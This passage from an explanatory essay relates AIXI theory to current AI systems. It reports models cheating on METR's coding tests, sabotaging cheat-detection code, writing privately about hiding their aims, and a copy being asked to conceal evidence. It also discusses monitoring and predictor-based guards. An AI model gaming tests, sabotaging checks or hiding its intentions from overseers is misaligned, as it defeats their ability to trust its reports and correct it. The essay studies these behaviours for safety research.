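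It seems unlikely that one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its divergence of 10 nats suggests. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

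The experiment supports the argument's claim that switching to simple behaviour incurs little KL penalty. It doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general, and it used Mixtral rather than Solomonoff induction. Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models, which removes the safeguard.

The paper's remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the administrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses assign "keep the backups" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 1, and "delete the backups" probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0. The imitator keeps the backups with probability 0.95, never deletes them, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.05. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close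 to the administrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of the imitator, and an agent kept this close to human behaviour may never do much that people cannot.

### Wyeth's case for AIXI

These results concern what can safely be built on top of a predictor, without examining its internal workings. In March 2026 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, argued that this is roughly the right level of abstraction for thinking about current models. He warned that his career gives him a reason to favour the theory.

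Wyeth's argument is about what researchers assume they can see and change inside a system. Some approaches assume a great deal. In assistance games, a machine tries to satisfy a person whose preferences it doesn't know. The person is a basic part of the mathematics, but a learned model need not contain a distinct object that corresponds to a person. Other approaches study the fine structure of a network as it learns. Wyeth doubts that anyone could use such detail to select the right behaviour, because nobody knows how to recognise it.

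AIXI has a learned predictor that is close to a black box, with planning for reward on top. Even a complete listing of its programs would not help much in understanding it, since no general method can determine what a program will do from its code. Wyeth thinks current systems are quite similar to AIXI. Pretrained networks are general predictors whose probabilities anyone with access can read, but methods for seeing inside them remain partial. Their later training also uses rewards. He thinks embeddedness matters less than AIXI's critics expected, because AI systems have so far improved AI by speeding up ordinary software engineering rather than by rewriting themselves.

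He concedes that reinforcement learning produces a policy with no visible plan, so the theory may overestimate what researchers can access. He sees the theory as a way to prepare designs for properties that engineers might one day supply, such as planning limited to the short term or caution in ambiguous situations.

A commenter who also likes AIXI raised the main objection, which is that the theory skips the hardest part of the problem, getting the intended goal into the system. AIXI's equation specifies its goal, whereas a trained network's goal, if it has one, comes from training and may differ from what the training rewarded, a mismatch called inner misalignment.

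Wyeth replied that AIXI has a similar problem. It has to learn what produces its rewards, and a bad prior could leave it permanently convinced of a wildly wrong explanation. It would still be maximising expected reward, but to an observer it might seem to have the wrong goal. Cohen added that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, although he doesn't think it is likely to be a problem for highly advanced agents.

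Wyeth also considered a system that pursues a substitute for reward and behaves well until something changes, such as the date. He takes this possibility less seriously after discussions with Cohen. Training has rewarded such a system across a huge range of tasks, and he sees no reason why a new year would disrupt its goals but not its abilities.

That reply is weaker than it looks. A system with a false belief about the world will sooner or later fail at something, and training will correct it. But if the system's goal differs from reward and has so far always led to the same actions as pursuing reward would, training has no failure to correct. The 2024 theorem relies on programs that agree until an unprecedented event. Such programs start with a low weight, which is in Wyeth's favour, but the weight is still above zero.

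### Cheating on tests

METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended on what METR did with attempts in which the model cheated:

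| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the wording of the instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated.

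People wanted working programs but measured passed tests, and the model found ways to pass without doing the work. Someone who had studied AIXI would expect roughly this. But METR was testing the model, not training it, so passing earned no reward, and an agent that pursued only its own reward signal would have had no obvious reason to game the tests. The model may have guessed that it was in training, or it may have kept a habit that training had rewarded.

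### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that trained systems do not generally aim at reward. In the common training methods he has in mind, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. If a robot receives reward when it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish and carrying it. It may later learn that pressing a button delivers the reward, but it has no habit of pressing buttons. He points out that evolution selected people for how many descendants they left, yet few people aim to leave as many as possible. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he thinks we can learn little about trained systems from this, because he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit.

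He therefore separates two things that people call "reward hacking". A system may find an unintended way to satisfy the test, or it may pursue the number itself. The difference shows only in some situations:

| What the system pursues | Copies hidden answers to pass a test | Overwrites its stored reward and abandons the test |
|---|---|---|
| A working program | No | No |
| A passed test | Yes | No |
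| The reward itself | Yes | Yes |

METR's examples all belong in the middle column, where the last two rows agree. The right-hand column has much less evidence. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that began with easily discovered gaming, such as flattering the user, and led up to a chance to edit its own reward function. According to Turner, it did so 8 times in 33,000. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence either, since "to get more reward" may only be a loose way of saying "to do well".

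Others disagree with him about how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted for other researchers, reports Gwern Branwen's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. Cohen bases his objection on what competence requires, using the example of an agent that plays a stream of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, work out where the score comes from, and act to raise it. Cohen says this is aiming at reward, whatever deeper motive one attributes to the agent, and that an agent with such a useful strategy would try it elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison with people because they are born with many drives that they did not learn from reward.

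Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had acquired other aims. But a language model has read about reward, and about intelligent machines that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training might strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He suggests a threshold for this: the system would choose reward in more than 70 per cent of clear choices, in many contexts, and would also try to influence the reward signal itself. Nobody appears to have published such a result.

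### Misconduct that earned no reward

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment that does not closely match either prediction. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew could be passed with those tricks. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed.

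The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour also got worse in situations where bad behaviour had not been rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning about hiding its real aims.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of its wider misconduct, including sabotage, although it still cheated just as much. The instruction should hardly matter for an agent like AIXI, because the same actions earned the same rewards under either instruction and sabotage earned nothing.

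The predicting half of AIXI explains this result better than the reward-seeking half. Suppose a model is continuing the work of a programmer it considers 99 per cent likely to be honest and 1 per cent likely to be a cheat. An honest programmer cheats on one task in a thousand, and a cheat on half of them. After one instance of cheating, the odds that the programmer is a cheat are 0.01 × 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.001, a probability of about 83 per cent, and cheats do other bad things too. If the instructions permit the trick, honest programmers use it as often as cheats do, and the probability stays at 1 per cent. The numbers are invented and training a network is not literally this calculation, but the example shows how a change of wording could have such a large effect.

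### Methods that owe nothing to AIXI

Most methods developers used in 2026 to find or prevent such behaviour came from working with neural networks. Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, such as deception, and test these patterns by strengthening or weakening them. AIXI has no such activity to examine, because its hypotheses are a list of all programs and its "beliefs" are a sum over them.

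Audits also require studying the particular system, because no theorem about ideal agents could show which biases a given model has learned. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit the known biases of the programs that graded it, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the model's hidden aim. Three succeeded, using the training data, the network's internals and ordinary questioning. The fourth had no access to the data or the internals, and failed.

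The choice of training data is a partial exception. Turner suggests that training models on stories about reward-seeking machines may help produce such machines. If so, developers could remove those stories or add examples of better conduct. AIXI's designers can't do this, because its prior depends on the lengths of programs. Training data largely serves as a trained model's prior, so AIXI theorists can describe the developers' approach as changing the prior, though the developers didn't need the theory to think of it.

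METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company and had avoided training it on the content of its private reasoning, because such training would have pushed it to hide its intentions. These practices work because the model reasons in readable text. The incidents OpenAI reported still included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

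An AIXI theorist would recognise that worry. An agent that gains from tampering also gains from behaving well until it can tamper safely, so good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about such an agent.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

If the danger comes from the part of a system that pursues reward, developers can try to build systems without that part. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the 2024 paper on trusted predictors, and his colleagues proposed a design they call Scientist AI. One model would produce theories to explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world.

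In terms of AIXI's equation, Bengio wants to keep the weighted sum over hypotheses and remove the maximisation over actions. The system would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it and infer the best explanation for that, whereas today's language models are trained to continue text as a person would. This approach should avoid the problem of the imitated programmer, because the system could explain why people cheat without having to imitate them.

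Bengio's plan also includes using the predictor to guard an ordinary agent. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and a proposed action could cause serious harm only under the least likely theory, with a probability of 5 per cent. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. A guard with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would block the action. A more cautious guard would use the worst plausible theory, as the imitator that asks for help does, and put the risk at 5 per cent.

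Turner rejects part of the reasoning behind the plan, Bengio's claim that reinforcement learning is unsafe because it produces reward maximisers by definition. But even if Turner is right, a predictor without goals could be useful, because the cheating and sabotage in Anthropic's experiment did not require a reward maximiser.

The harder problem is keeping a predictor from becoming part of an agent. A predictor can guard an agent by estimating the probability that each plan will cause harm, but a network trained to approximate these probabilities will underestimate some. An agent that searches through enough plans may find one whose danger the guard has underestimated. The owner of a good predictor can also ask it which action would most probably raise next year's profits, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program that repeats those steps makes the predictor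 part of an agent.
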